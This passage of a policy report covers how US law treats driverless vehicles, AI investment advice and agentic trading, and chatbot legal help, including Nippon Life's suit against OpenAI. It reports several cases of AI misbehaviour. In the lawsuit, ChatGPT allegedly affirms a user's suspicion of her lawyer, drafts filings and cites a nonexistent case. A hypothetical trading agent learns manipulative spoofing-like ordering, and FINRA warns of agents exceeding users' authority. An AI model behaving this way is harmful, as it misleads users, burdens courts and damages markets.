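NHTSA has begun eight rulemakings to adapt its standards to vehicles without drivers. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* lists proposed changes to the rules on brakes, transmission shifting, tire placards, and windshield wipers and defrosters. The agency also intends to revise the standards on controls and displays, lighting, mirrors, stability control, sun visors and warning labels. It predicts that individual exemptions may become unnecessary once it finishes. The proposed and planned changes cover seven of the eight standards in Zoox's exemption but not the one on glass, so Zoox might still need permission for its windshield.

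In September, NHTSA said it hoped to finish in the coming months and that the existing standards remain in force until then. Axios says Tesla is betting that its reading of the rules will survive the audit or that the government will change the rules before the dispute matters. The bet is reasonable. Tesla's engineering chief, Lars Moravy, told investors that the company had "a great relationship" with Morrison and had been open with the agency about its plans for years.

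New standards normally apply to vehicles built after they take effect, so they would not by themselves legalize the first 1,000 or so Cybercabs. An interim rule that NHTSA issued in July might help with those, because it lets the administrator extend an exemption to vehicles built before the exemption was granted. The rule allowed Zoox to bring its demonstration fleet into paid service, and Tesla could ask for the same treatment.

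The outcome could be unfair to Zoox even if no one is hurt. Zoox spent four years going through self-certification, an audit and two exemptions, and it received a capped fleet with extra reporting. If Tesla's certification stands, or if the new rules arrive before NHTSA decides, Tesla will have reached the market with no cap and fewer conditions. Other companies would learn to certify their vehicles first and defend the certification afterward. InsideEVs points out that General Motors went through the official channel for the Origin, a shuttle without driver controls from its subsidiary Cruise, and did not win approval before Cruise shut down.

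Safety groups worry less about which company gets ahead than about whether the vehicles are safe. Cathy Chase, who leads Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, told Axios in August that there seemed to be "a finger on the scale" for mass deployment without evidence of safety. Given Waymo's record, that criticism is too broad for driverless cars in general, but it is fair to Zoox and Tesla, which have done much less driving. TTD's *Zoox Must Adhere to National Roadway Safety Standards* (2026) sets out transport unions' objections to Zoox's application. The unions' members drive buses and other vehicles for a living and could lose their jobs, which is a reason to check their safety claims but not to dismiss them.

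These critics' best argument is about the order of NHTSA's changes. The agency expects to remove the requirements for human controls within months, but its $5 million project with an industry standards body to develop performance standards for driving software will take three years. In the meantime, companies could build any number of vehicles without human controls and would no longer need the exemptions through which NHTSA now imposes reporting duties and operating terms. The agency could fill the gap by extending some of the conditions it set for Zoox to all such vehicles, beginning with the duty to report inappropriate stops.

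Rob Grant, a former executive at Cruise and two other companies, told Axios after the Zoox decision that NHTSA's statement about its authority would help Tesla certify the Cybercab. He was right that the quality of Tesla's software is not a central question in certification. But the statement did not resolve the issue of the missing pedal, which NHTSA has been asking about since September. The agency is examining Tesla's driving software in separate investigations, which Condon describes. One concerns crashes in fog, sun glare and other poor visibility, including one that killed a pedestrian. Another covers dozens of cases in which Teslas ran red lights or strayed into oncoming lanes while the software handled part of the driving.

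### State permits for the driving and the taxi service

A company with federal permission may still need state approval to carry passengers. After receiving its federal exemption, Zoox had to satisfy regulators in Nevada and California before it could charge for rides there.

State requirements vary widely. A 2025 Texas law requires companies to get authorization from the state's motor vehicle department before operating vehicles without a human driver. Applicants certify, among other things, that their vehicles can obey traffic laws and meet the federal standards. For the Cybercab, Texas is therefore relying partly on Tesla's own certification to NHTSA that the vehicle meets those standards, which include no test of driving.

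California has a more demanding system with two regulators. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether an automated vehicle may use the roads, with separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers, and issues its own permits for automated service. Waymo received permission to test without a driver in 2018, the DMV's deployment permit in 2021, and the commission's approval to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco in August 2023. During those years, Waymo had to report collisions and how often its safety drivers took over during testing.

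Tesla entered the same market through a much shorter process. In March 2025, the commission gave it a charter-party carrier permit, the kind limousine companies use. The permit allows prearranged rides with a human driver, and the commission reviews matters such as insurance, vehicle inspections and drivers' records. That summer, Tesla opened a ride service to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area. An employee sat in the driver's seat while Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), did much of the driving.

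This was lawful because California does not count software that needs constant human supervision as an autonomous vehicle. Tesla held the DMV's permit for testing with a safety driver but neither of the driverless permits. Its customers could use much the same app as in Austin, where Tesla offers a robotaxi service, but California law treated their trips as chauffeured rides.

The distinction is sensible in principle because a licensed driver is responsible for the car, just as a clinician was responsible for each of Doctronic's first renewals. Anyone who drives for Uber in a Tesla can also already use the same software. But supervising a machine for hours is different from driving. People pay less attention when the software rarely makes mistakes, and the charter permit process does not check whether a company has planned for this. The incidents in NHTSA's red-light investigation involved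 partial self-driving software with a person responsible at the wheel.

Under the arrangement, Tesla could carry paying passengers and collect driving data in California without the reporting that came with the state's autonomous vehicle permits, but it could not remove the driver. By September 2026, according to Condon, its robotaxi network had spread from Austin to five more cities, all in Texas and Florida. California's permits appear to have held back the driverless service while allowing a version with a human in the car, roughly as the state intended.

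### Aurora and the warning triangles

Trucking is different because the federal government regulates drivers as well as vehicles. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), a sister agency to NHTSA, sets rules for how long truckers may drive, how they inspect their trucks and what they do after a breakdown. FMCSA's position is that its rules do not require a human driver in the cab, though some of them describe tasks that only a human can do.

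One of those tasks is setting out warning triangles, which requires someone on board to carry them. If a truck stops on a highway or its shoulder for longer than a short traffic delay, the driver must place three warning devices on the road within ten minutes. On a divided highway, they go about 10, 100 and 200 feet behind the truck.

In January 2023, the driverless truck developer Aurora and Waymo, which then had a trucking program, asked the FMCSA for an exemption to use flashing beacons instead of warning triangles. The beacons would be mounted on the cab and switch on as soon as the truck stopped. The law lets the agency grant an exemption for up to five years if the alternative is likely to be at least as safe. Aurora submitted studies of how drivers responded to the beacons. It also had a good practical argument that a person walking along a highway with triangles can be hit by a car.

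The FMCSA refused the exemption in December 2024. It found insufficient evidence of equal safety and objected that the request would have covered a whole class of operators. Triangles warn drivers well before they reach the truck, but a beacon on the cab may not be visible in time if the truck has stopped beyond a bend or the crest of a hill. Aurora sued the following month. Without an exemption, it would have to keep people close enough to its routes to reach any stopped truck within ten minutes, which would remove much of the saving from a driverless truck.

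Aurora nevertheless began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. That October, under the Trump administration, the FMCSA gave the company a waiver to use its beacons. The law limits such waivers to three months, so Aurora still needed an exemption or a rule change for the long term.

The triangle rule would have burdened a new company for a reason unrelated to how well its trucks drive. But the FMCSA did make Aurora produce evidence that a beacon warns other drivers as well as three triangles do, and it turned the company down when it thought the evidence was weak. No federal rule required Aurora to produce comparable evidence that its software could drive a loaded truck at highway speed.

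## AI investment advice and trading under broker-dealer and adviser rules

Congress regulated finance by type of business, and no federal rule sets a technical standard for software that recommends a stock. Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, anyone in the business of trading securities for other people, or of advising them about securities, normally has to register. Whether an AI company must register depends on what its product does for the customer, which can change during a single conversation.

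### The definitions of broker and adviser

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 defines a broker as a person in the business of "effecting transactions in securities for the account of others." Securities include shares, bonds and investment funds. The act doesn't define "effecting," so courts and the SEC consider whether the person is paid for each trade, recruits investors, handles their money or regularly helps carry out their orders. No single factor is decisive, although payment per trade counts heavily.

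The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers anyone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. The SEC reads compensation broadly, so a subscription that also pays for other services can count. Large advisers register with the SEC, and most small ones register with a state.

The definitions of broker and investment adviser both apply to companies as well as people, and neither has an exception for software. *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), from the law firm Debevoise, concludes that an AI tool that generates investment advice could trigger adviser registration. It also concludes that the developer or operator of a tool built to place trades for others could be a broker, depending on what the tool does.

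### One conversation, step by step

Suppose a woman with $40,000 in savings pays for a general chatbot and asks it how to start investing. It explains that an index fund buys the shares in a market index, such as the S&P 500, and usually charges low fees. This is advice about securities in a loose sense, and the SEC took the view in a 1987 release that general advice can count as investment advice even if it names no particular security. Newspapers and textbooks explain index funds every day without registering as advisers, and the law has an exclusion meant to protect publishers.

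She then connects her bank account. The chatbot's owner does not become an adviser when the chatbot reads her balance or tells her that she spends too much on restaurants, because neither is advice about securities. But if the chatbot tells her to keep $15,000 in cash and divide the other $25,000 among three named funds, the owner arguably has to register as an investment adviser. The company is then charging her for advice about particular securities that fits her circumstances, and it does the same for many other customers.

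As with medical questions, the company can argue that it sells a general assistant and is not in the business of giving investment advice. That argument is weaker if the company has built a finance section and invites users to connect their accounts. A disclaimer should also help less here than under the device rules, because the adviser definition depends on what the company does and is paid for rather than on the product's intended use.

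Finally, she tells the chatbot to go ahead, and it sends the orders to her brokerage. Its owner may now also be a broker, because it regularly takes part in her trades. But the brokerage holds her money and carries out the orders, and if the owner collects only a flat subscription, it isn't paid per trade. A share of the brokerage's revenue from each order would make the case for registration much stronger. Sending the orders is therefore less certain to trigger registration than recommending the trades. If the chatbot chooses what to buy and when without asking her, that strengthens the argument that its owner is an adviser, because the chatbot is then managing her money.

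### The exclusion for publishers

The Advisers Act excludes the publisher of a genuine newspaper, magazine or financial publication "of general and regular circulation." The leading case on these words is the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Lowe v. SEC*. Christopher Lowe ran a registered advisory firm until 1981, when the SEC revoked its registration because of his criminal convictions, one of them for misappropriating a client's money. He kept publishing investment newsletters with thousands of subscribers, and the SEC sued to stop him. All eight justices who took part sided with Lowe.

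Five justices relied on the exclusion for publishers. They found that Lowe's newsletters offered disinterested commentary to the general public, that he was not paid to promote stocks, and that he did not time his issues to particular market events. But they presumed the newsletters were exempt only as long as his communications with subscribers stayed "entirely impersonal" and did not become a relationship of trust like that between an adviser and a client. The other three justices sided with Lowe on free speech grounds. They also distinguished publishing from taking charge of a client's affairs and exercising judgment based on that client's needs.

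The chatbot's explanation of index funds is close to what the court protected, although an answer written for one reader doesn't circulate in the usual sense. Its advice on dividing the $25,000 is personal. An AI company could argue that the court was worried about human advisers who win a client's confidence and then abuse it, and that software forms no such relationship. But people do come to trust chatbots, as Scott Winters says he did with his dizzy spells, and the company behind the chatbot may have its own interest in what they buy.

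Automatic trading further weakens a publisher's claim to the exclusion. In 2006 a federal court in Vermont refused to dismiss the SEC's case against Terry's Tips, an options newsletter whose subscribers could have their brokers carry out its trades automatically. That arrangement closely resembles an AI agent connected to a brokerage account. Still, no court appears to have decided whether a chatbot's personalized answers fit the exclusion, and *Lowe* shows that judges are wary of applying a licensing law to speech.

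### What a registered firm owes its customers

A registered adviser is a fiduciary, so it owes its clients a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires it to understand the client before recommending anything. In the example, it would have to consider whether the woman has expensive credit card debt she should pay off first. The duty of loyalty requires it to put her interests ahead of its own and disclose its conflicts.

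Brokers work under a narrower rule, Regulation Best Interest, which has applied since 2020. When a broker recommends a security to a retail customer, it must have a reasonable basis for believing that the recommendation is in that customer's best interest. Debevoise explains that the firm must be able to show how it weighed the costs, the customer's profile and the reasonably available alternatives. This is difficult if the firm uses a language model that cannot reliably identify which information led to its recommendation. The regulation applies only when the broker makes a recommendation, so a customer who picks her own stocks through a brokerage app gets none of this protection. The status of AI agents depends largely on this exclusion.

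A broker-dealer's duty to supervise its software extends to the chatbots its staff consult. If an employee passes on a stock tip from ChatGPT, the firm is as responsible for it as if it were the employee's own. Examiners from the SEC and FINRA can inspect registered firms and demand their records. The SEC has brought cases over automated trading. Debevoise cites BlueCrest Capital, which the SEC charged with failing to disclose that an algorithm managed a significant portion of client assets and performed worse than the firm's human traders.

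None of these duties requires testing the AI before customers use it. An adviser registers by filing forms about its ownership, business, fees and disciplinary history, and the SEC does not examine its model. Waymo's certification of its cars similarly didn't cover the driving. But customers do get a firm that has to justify its advice afterward. Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, points to this accountability when he argues that AI already knows enough to replace human advisers but has no legal obligation to the people it advises, according to IBTimes UK's *MIT Professor Warns AI Can Give Financial Advice*.

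### Whether a prompt is a record

Examiners depend on records, and the most useful records of AI use are employees' prompts and the models' answers. SEC Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 list the records that broker-dealers must make and keep, including business communications, which firms must generally preserve for at least three years. *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (Saurack, 2026) explains that neither the SEC nor FINRA has stated whether these rules cover prompts or answers.

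The dispute is over whether a prompt is more like an internet search or a message to a colleague. Firms have not traditionally kept employees' searches as records, but they must keep messages between employees. If a broker types "bonds maturing in 2031" into an AI tool, that looks like a search. If she describes a client's divorce and asks whether he should sell his shares, it looks much more like consulting a colleague, and the answer may be the only evidence of why she recommended the sale. Lawyers are advising firms to keep the logs, and Saurack suggests treating any exchange that involves customer information as a record by default. Advisers have the same problem with software that takes meeting notes. Compliance experts quoted in InvestmentNews' *AI meeting notetakers spark hidden compliance risks for RIAs* (2026) warn that it creates business records without anyone paying much attention.

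These rules apply only to registered firms. If a customer asks her own chatbot for advice and then has it trade through her brokerage, the brokerage receives and records the order. The reasons for the trade remain in her conversation with the chatbot, which the AI company has no comparable duty to keep.

### Four positions in the market

AI companies and brokerages have settled into four different arrangements, and a customer's protection depends on which one she happens to use.

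| Arrangement | Registered firm | What the AI may do | Who answers for bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A brokerage adds its own AI, as Morgan Stanley and Public have | The brokerage | Suggest strategies or trade, within limits the firm sets | The brokerage, if the AI's output counts as its recommendation |
| Coinbase Advisor | Coinbase Advisors, LLC | Recommend a portfolio; the customer approves each action | Coinbase Advisors, as a fiduciary |
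| ChatGPT linked to bank accounts | None announced | Read accounts and answer questions | Unsettled |
| An outside agent connected to Robinhood | Robinhood, as the brokerage | Trade in a separate account, without approval of each trade if the customer allows it | The customer, under Robinhood's terms; the law is unsettled |

The first arrangement fits the existing rules best. Saurack reports that Morgan Stanley planned to test digital assistants that talk to wealth management clients at any hour, analyze their investments and suggest strategies. The bank promised constant human oversight and said the assistants would not make portfolio decisions on their own. It needs no new license for this, and its existing duties apply to the assistants. The brokerage app Public began offering agents in March 2026. Miczulski reports in *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* that customers must approve an agent before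 it goes live and that all activity stays inside Public's own system. SoFi entered the market by buying Composer Securities. The trading tool that came with the purchase follows rules that customers set and can first test on past prices.

### What Coinbase registered

The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase calls its Advisor product "the AI-powered, SEC-registered advisor you can trust." According to the small print on the same page, the registered investment adviser and commodity trading adviser is a company, Coinbase Advisors, LLC, but a reader could easily take the description to mean that the SEC had registered the AI. The small print also states that registration does not imply endorsement by the regulators.

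Coinbase Advisors' *Form CRS* (2026), filed on April 24, is clearer than the company's marketing. The form, a short summary that advisers must give retail investors, describes automated advice delivered only through a digital interface. The firm does not manage or monitor accounts. It conducts "periodic reviews" of the language model's outputs to check that recommendations remain consistent with the program's objectives, but the form doesn't specify how often these reviews happen or how many answers they cover.

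Coinbase Advisors charges no advisory fee but may instead share in the revenue its affiliates earn when customers trade on their exchanges or leave digital assets in their custody. The company acknowledges in the form that this gives it an incentive to steer customers toward those services. A human adviser can have the same conflict, but a model could act on it in millions of conversations, and a customer would find it hard to tell whether a suggestion to move her savings into a Coinbase product served her goals or the company's.

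Even so, this is the only one of the four arrangements in which a company with an AI adviser has clearly accepted a fiduciary's duties for the AI's advice. It also suggests that a company can register if it wants to, at least if it has Coinbase's money and lawyers. Meeting those duties afterward is harder. Coinbase warns on its product page that the AI's outputs may be inaccurate and "should not be your only source of information." The warning is sensible, but a registered adviser can't use it to escape its duty of care.

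### ChatGPT and the user's accounts

OpenAI added personal finance tools to ChatGPT in May 2026, first for American subscribers to its expensive Pro plan. Users connect their accounts through Plaid, a company that links apps to banks. Quartz (2026) reports that the tools work with more than 12,000 institutions, including Chase, Schwab and Robinhood, and that a dashboard shows users their portfolio performance, spending, subscriptions and upcoming bills.

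The product in the example does more than explain index funds but does not place trades, so the open question is whether OpenAI is an adviser. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Taps Plaid to Connect Bank Accounts* reports that the tools can answer questions about investment risks and goal planning, and that OpenAI says they do not replace professional financial advice. If a user with most of his savings in one technology company asks whether that is too risky, a useful answer has to address that specific security and his own finances.

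Much therefore depends on how specific ChatGPT's answers are, which OpenAI controls through training. OpenAI could train the model to explain the danger of holding only one stock without recommending a sale or naming a replacement. This change would give users less of the help they wanted, unlike deleting a chatbot's claim to be a doctor.

That would hurt some users. More than a third of consumers used tools such as ChatGPT and Claude for investment guidance, according to a McKinsey report cited by Fortune (2026). A McKinsey expert told the magazine that fewer people are becoming advisers and that those who remain increasingly focus on the wealthiest investors. If a chatbot tells the woman with $40,000 to pay off her credit card and buy a low-cost index fund, she has received better advice than many people pay for.

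The danger is greater when people ask a chatbot to beat the market. Debevoise describes a Reddit user who had ChatGPT run a live portfolio of very small companies. The portfolio at first beat the S&P 500 by nearly 30%, but it trailed the index by about 24% by the twelfth week and by roughly 35% by late October 2025. In a separate experiment, a basket of stocks chosen by ChatGPT gained nearly 42% in two years and beat several popular funds. Neither case proves much about skill, since one portfolio can do well or badly by luck, but they do show how easily a good first month could mislead someone.

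### Outside agents with an order button

Robinhood lets customers connect an AI agent of their choice, such as Claude or ChatGPT, through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI systems use outside services. According to LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), by lawyers at Husch Blackwell, the agent can see all the customer's Robinhood accounts, including account numbers, positions and past orders, but can trade only in a separate account that the customer has funded. The customer can require the agent to ask before each trade or let it act alone.

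The separate account is a good safeguard because it limits losses to an amount the customer chose, as long as she doesn't keep adding money. Her data has less protection. OpenAI's finance feature hides full account numbers from ChatGPT, according to The Next Web, while an agent connected to Robinhood receives them.

Robinhood's disclosures put nearly all the responsibility on the customer. *Put institutional power to work* states that Robinhood "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit these AI agents." This disclaimer can help Robinhood legally because a broker's duties cover its own business and its own recommendations. If the agent belongs to someone else and Robinhood recommends neither the agent nor its trades, the company can argue that the customer is making her own decisions, as if she were copying trades from a magazine.

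The comparison is partly fair, because brokerages have never had to vet the places where customers get their ideas. But a magazine cannot send orders, whereas Robinhood built and advertises the connection that lets an agent do so, and it earns money when the agent trades. According to The Information, Robinhood charges no commission on stocks and is paid by the trading firms to which it sends customers' orders. Customers or outside AI providers pay to run the models.

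A customer can therefore go through all three steps of the example without any company accepting responsibility for the advice. ChatGPT suggests the portfolio, and OpenAI says this doesn't replace professional advice. Robinhood carries out the trade and says it recommended nothing. Robinhood's chief legal officer, Daniel Gallagher, has warned that AI platforms give advice with little oversight. He was a Republican SEC commissioner from 2011 to 2015, according to Bloomberg Law's *Robinhood Legal Chief’s Compensation Jumps to Nearly $11 Million* (2026). He is right, but Robinhood connects its customers to those platforms and does not oversee them either.

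It takes a client a few minutes to hire an AI agent to manage her money, but registered advisers are apparently not yet allowed to hire one to manage client money. Robb Baldwin, who founded TradePMR, a Robinhood business that serves independent advisers, described this restriction at a conference, according to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood brings AI-powered Cortex to RIAs on TradePMR*.

Few have done so. By early July, Robinhood's 27.7 million customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for agents, and some were using the agents mainly for research. But the products are spreading quickly. Robinhood started with stocks and soon added options. Finder reports that it has since added crypto and its own agents, which need no outside AI. Robinhood can't say that those agents belong to someone else, which weakens its case for staying outside Regulation Best Interest.

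Coinbase also lets outside agents trade, and *Coinbase Now Lets AI Agents Trade in Your Crypto Account* (Daodu, 2026) finds that users bear most of the risk there too. The broker and adviser definitions apply only to securities, so they do not cover an agent that buys only bitcoin, which US regulators treat as a commodity.

### The missing intent

Some market abuse rules pose a different problem with AI agents because they depend on what the trader meant to do. Spoofing, for example, means placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone can trade against it, usually to create a false impression of demand. The law firm writing on LexBlog points out that the Commodity Exchange Act's ban on spoofing depends on that intent, and that rules against manipulation require someone to have acted intentionally or recklessly.

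If a customer tells an AI agent only to make money, and the agent discovers that placing and withdrawing large orders moves the price in its favor, the customer may not know this is happening. The developer did not choose the trades, and the brokerage disclaims any supervision. Regulators have held firms responsible for their trading algorithms, but those were usually programs that the firm had written or selected for its own trading. In December 2024, staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures markets, reminded firms that existing duties apply to AI, but did not explain how to find intent in an autonomous system.

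### What regulators have done so far

FINRA and the SEC describe their rules as technology-neutral, meaning that a firm has the same duties whether it uses a person, a spreadsheet or a language model. FINRA told its members so in June 2024. A registered firm therefore can't escape its duties by blaming its AI, and regulators don't have to rewrite the rules for each new model. But this principle doesn't settle whether the rules cover a company that denies being a broker-dealer or adviser.

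In July 2023 the SEC proposed a more specific rule on predictive data analytics, its term for technology that predicts or steers investors' behavior. Brokers and advisers would have had to identify conflicts of interest in such technology and eliminate or neutralize those that put the firm's interest first. Coinbase Advisors might then have had to do more than disclose its share of its affiliates' revenue. Industry groups reasonably objected that the definition was broad enough to cover ordinary software. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, under new leadership. Even if adopted, the rule would have applied only to registered firms, so it would have added to Coinbase's burden without affecting OpenAI.

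FINRA has been more active, and its annual oversight report, published in December 2025, covered AI agents for the first time. Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) lists the risks FINRA identified, such as agents that exceed the user's intended authority, decisions that nobody can reconstruct afterward, and badly designed incentives that lead an agent to act against investors. FINRA encouraged firms to track what their agents do, decide where a human must step in, and keep logs of prompts and outputs. The suggestion to keep logs nearly answers the question about records, but it is guidance on good practice and does not settle what Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 require.

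In January 2026 a senior FINRA official, Greg Ruppert, asked member firms to report how they were using AI agents, to help shape future guidance. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026) notes that some firms were already exploring agents that devise trading strategies and execute orders with varying degrees of human oversight. FINRA can easily consult its members because it regulates them, but most developers of the outside agents that now trade at Robinhood are not members.

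Seven Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, including Bill Foster and Brad Sherman, raised that problem with SEC Chairman Paul Atkins on June 23, less than a month after Robinhood's launch. Their letter of 13 questions (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026) asked when an AI agent or its developer would have to register as a broker, dealer or investment adviser. It also asked whether a customer's choice to use an outside agent relieves the brokerage of any of its duties, and whether the SEC had given any platform formal approval or relief before the platform launched agentic trading. Other questions concerned herding, in which many agents trained on similar data make the same trades at once and amplify a fall in prices.

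The most important question is whether OpenAI and Anthropic should already have registered as advisers or, like newspapers, don't have to. The Husch Blackwell lawyers expect that answering it through case-by-case enforcement could take years of litigation, as it did with crypto. The SEC could settle much of this with a short statement that personalized recommendations of named securities count as advice, whether a person or a chatbot writes them. The developers could then register, as Coinbase did, or limit their chatbots to general explanations.

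The lawmakers wanted answers by July 31, but no reply had become public by early December. The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026) reports that in October the head of the SEC's investment management division told advisers not to wait for guidance on AI. Firms that already know they are advisers can follow that advice.

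## Legal advice by chatbots and by AI law firms

Coinbase could register a company as an investment adviser, but in most US states an AI company cannot get an equivalent license to practice law. The courts license only individuals and, with few exceptions, let only lawyers own law firms. A company that wants to offer the public legal help has to argue that its product gives only information, work through licensed lawyers, or go to one of the few places that license firms with nonlawyer owners.

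### Legal information and legal advice

Every state forbids the unauthorized practice of law, which means giving legal advice or representation without a license. Anyone may explain what the law says. Roughly speaking, advice begins when someone applies the law to another person's situation and tells him what to do. Suppose a credit card company sues a man for $3,000. A website may tell him that he must file an answer by a certain date and that some debts are too old to collect in court. But a neighbor who reads his bank statements, tells him that his debt is too old and shows him which box to tick is probably practicing law. The man may do all of this for himself because people are allowed to represent themselves.

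States define legal practice broadly. The Illinois Supreme Court's definition, which the insurer Nippon Life (2026) quotes in its lawsuit against OpenAI, includes preparing court papers, giving "all advice to clients" and taking any action for them in matters connected with the law. The Illinois State Bar Association's *ISBA Professional Conduct Advisory Opinion* describes an earlier opinion that a layperson may complete and file corporate forms from the secretary of state's office, but someone else who advises her on completing them engages in unauthorized practice.

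Courts have been more lenient toward books than toward software. In 1967 New York's highest court let Norman Dacey keep selling *How to Avoid Probate!*, a book of forms with instructions, because he addressed the general public and had no relationship with any particular reader. In 1999 a federal court in Texas found that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that asked questions and filled in legal forms, amounted to practicing law. Within months Texas changed its statute to allow such programs if they clearly stated that they were not a substitute for a lawyer, and an appeals court then threw out the ruling.

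The closest precedent for a chatbot is *In re Reynoso*, a 2007 decision by the federal appeals court for the western states. A bankruptcy website took a customer's financial details, decided where to list them on the forms and chose which legal exemptions would let him keep his property. The court found that this went well beyond typing up his answers and held the site's operator responsible for unauthorized practice of law, even though software had made the choices. ChatGPT makes many more choices for its users than that website did.

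DoNotPay, which called itself "the world's first robot lawyer," went from helping people contest parking tickets to offering to draft legal documents before a regulator acted. In January 2023 its founder, Joshua Browder, dropped a plan to feed arguments through an earpiece to a defendant in traffic court, saying state bar officials had threatened him with prosecution. A small Illinois law firm sued DoNotPay for unauthorized practice, but a federal judge dismissed the case that November because the firm could not show that the service had harmed it.

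In September 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices false advertising, alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, to notify past subscribers and to stop claiming that its service performed like a real lawyer unless it had evidence. The order let the company continue offering legal help. As with Character.AI's fake psychiatrist, the legal exposure came mainly from presenting a chatbot as a professional.

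Upsolve, a nonprofit that helps people file for bankruptcy, challenged the licensing rules themselves. It wanted to train volunteers who were not lawyers to give New Yorkers free advice on completing the state's one-page answer form for debt collection lawsuits. In 2022 it sued the state's attorney general, Letitia James, arguing that punishing this advice would violate the First Amendment. A federal judge agreed that the rules restricted speech based on its content, which is very hard for a state to justify, and barred the attorney general from enforcing them against the program.

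The appeals court set aside that order in September 2025. It agreed that the rules restricted speech, but applied a more lenient test because they did so regardless of the message. The lower court then had to decide whether the rules served an important public purpose without restricting much more speech than necessary. *Upsolve v. James* therefore helps AI companies somewhat by treating legal advice as speech, but the more lenient test makes licensing laws easier to defend. Upsolve's volunteers, who worked from a training manual and a one-page form, also made a more sympathetic case than a chatbot that will draft anything.

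### The lawsuit over a settled disability claim

On March 4, 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago. Graciela Dela Torre, who had disability insurance with Nippon through her employer, had sued Nippon in December 2022 for stopping her benefits. They settled on January 2, 2024, with Nippon paying her and Dela Torre giving up all claims related to the policy. The court dismissed the case with prejudice, so she could not bring it again.

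A year later, on January 3, 2025, Dela Torre wrote to her lawyer that the settlement contained errors and that she wanted to reopen it. He replied on January 7 that she could not. According to Nippon, she uploaded his letter to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT said that he was. She fired her lawyers and asked the chatbot how to undo the agreement.

Nippon alleges that ChatGPT proposed a motion under Rule 60(b), the federal rule for reopening a final judgment, on the grounds that Dela Torre's lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page and that she had learned some of the terms only later. It also alleges that ChatGPT drafted the motion's introduction, statement of facts and request to the court. Dela Torre filed the motion on January 22, followed by 21 more motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements. On February 13 the judge refused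 to reopen the case and wrote that her "second thoughts are not a valid reason" to do so.

By then she had sued two other companies, with a complaint that Nippon attributes to ChatGPT, and in March she added Nippon to that case. A year later she had filed at least 44 motions, demands and other requests. One cited a federal decision called *Carr v. Gateway, Inc.* that does not exist. When Nippon's lawyers asked ChatGPT about the case, it supplied a summary with the same false citation. The Illinois Supreme Court decided a real case of that name about arbitration in 2011, so ChatGPT seems to have attached the wrong court, date and citation to it, although Nippon describes *Carr* as a pure invention. Either way, a person without a legal database would have had trouble discovering the mistake.

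Nippon accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement contract, helping Dela Torre abuse the court process, and practicing law without a license. It wants $300,000 for its legal costs and $10 million in punitive damages. It also wants the court to declare that OpenAI broke Illinois law and to ban the company from practicing law in the state.

Nippon's own timeline weakens its contract claim. To win, Nippon must show that OpenAI knew of the settlement and intentionally persuaded Dela Torre to break it. But before the conversation that Nippon describes, she had already told her lawyer that she wanted to reopen the case. ChatGPT may have strengthened her resolve and made the filings possible, but it did not give her the idea. Nippon also infers OpenAI's knowledge of the settlement from what she typed into the chatbot, which OpenAI's employees may never have seen.

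The National Law Review points out that a court can rule on the abuse-of-process claim without deciding whether an AI can practice law. But the claim requires an improper purpose, and Nippon alleges that Dela Torre's purpose was revenge. To hold OpenAI liable on this claim, Nippon has to show that the company knowingly helped her.

Nippon's licensing claim fits the facts best. Kalish (2026) writes in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* that it would be "an open-and-shut case" if a friend without a license had chosen the legal grounds and written the motion. Unlike the law firm that sued DoNotPay, Nippon can also show what the harm cost it. However, Nippon was never OpenAI's customer, and licensing laws mainly protect the people who receive bad advice.

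### OpenAI's motion to dismiss

In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. According to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*, the company mainly argued that ChatGPT "is not a person" and does not possess or apply any legal expertise. OpenAI added that Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use ChatGPT to do so, and that it was up to the judge in her case to decide whether her arguments were proper. Users also agree not to treat ChatGPT's answers as a substitute for professional advice. According to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026), OpenAI argued in the motion that Nippon should direct its complaint at the people who misuse the chatbot.

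OpenAI's point about self-representation is strong. A person who writes her own motion with the help of a textbook is not breaking the law, and neither is the publisher. Judges can also fine a litigant who floods the court, or require her to get permission for further filings. But a fine on someone who lives on disability payments is unlikely to cover Nippon's $300,000.

The argument that ChatGPT is not a person is less persuasive, because Nippon sued OpenAI, a company with legal obligations. If software could never practice law, any firm could escape the licensing rules by replacing its unlicensed advisers with a program. *In re Reynoso* rejected roughly that result. *Lola v. Skadden*, a 2015 dispute about overtime pay for a lawyer who reviewed documents, gives OpenAI some support. In that case, a federal appeals court reasoned that tasks a machine could do entirely by itself are not legal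 practice. That was a reasonable way to describe sorting documents in 2015, but applied to current models, it would reduce the work reserved for licensed lawyers every year.

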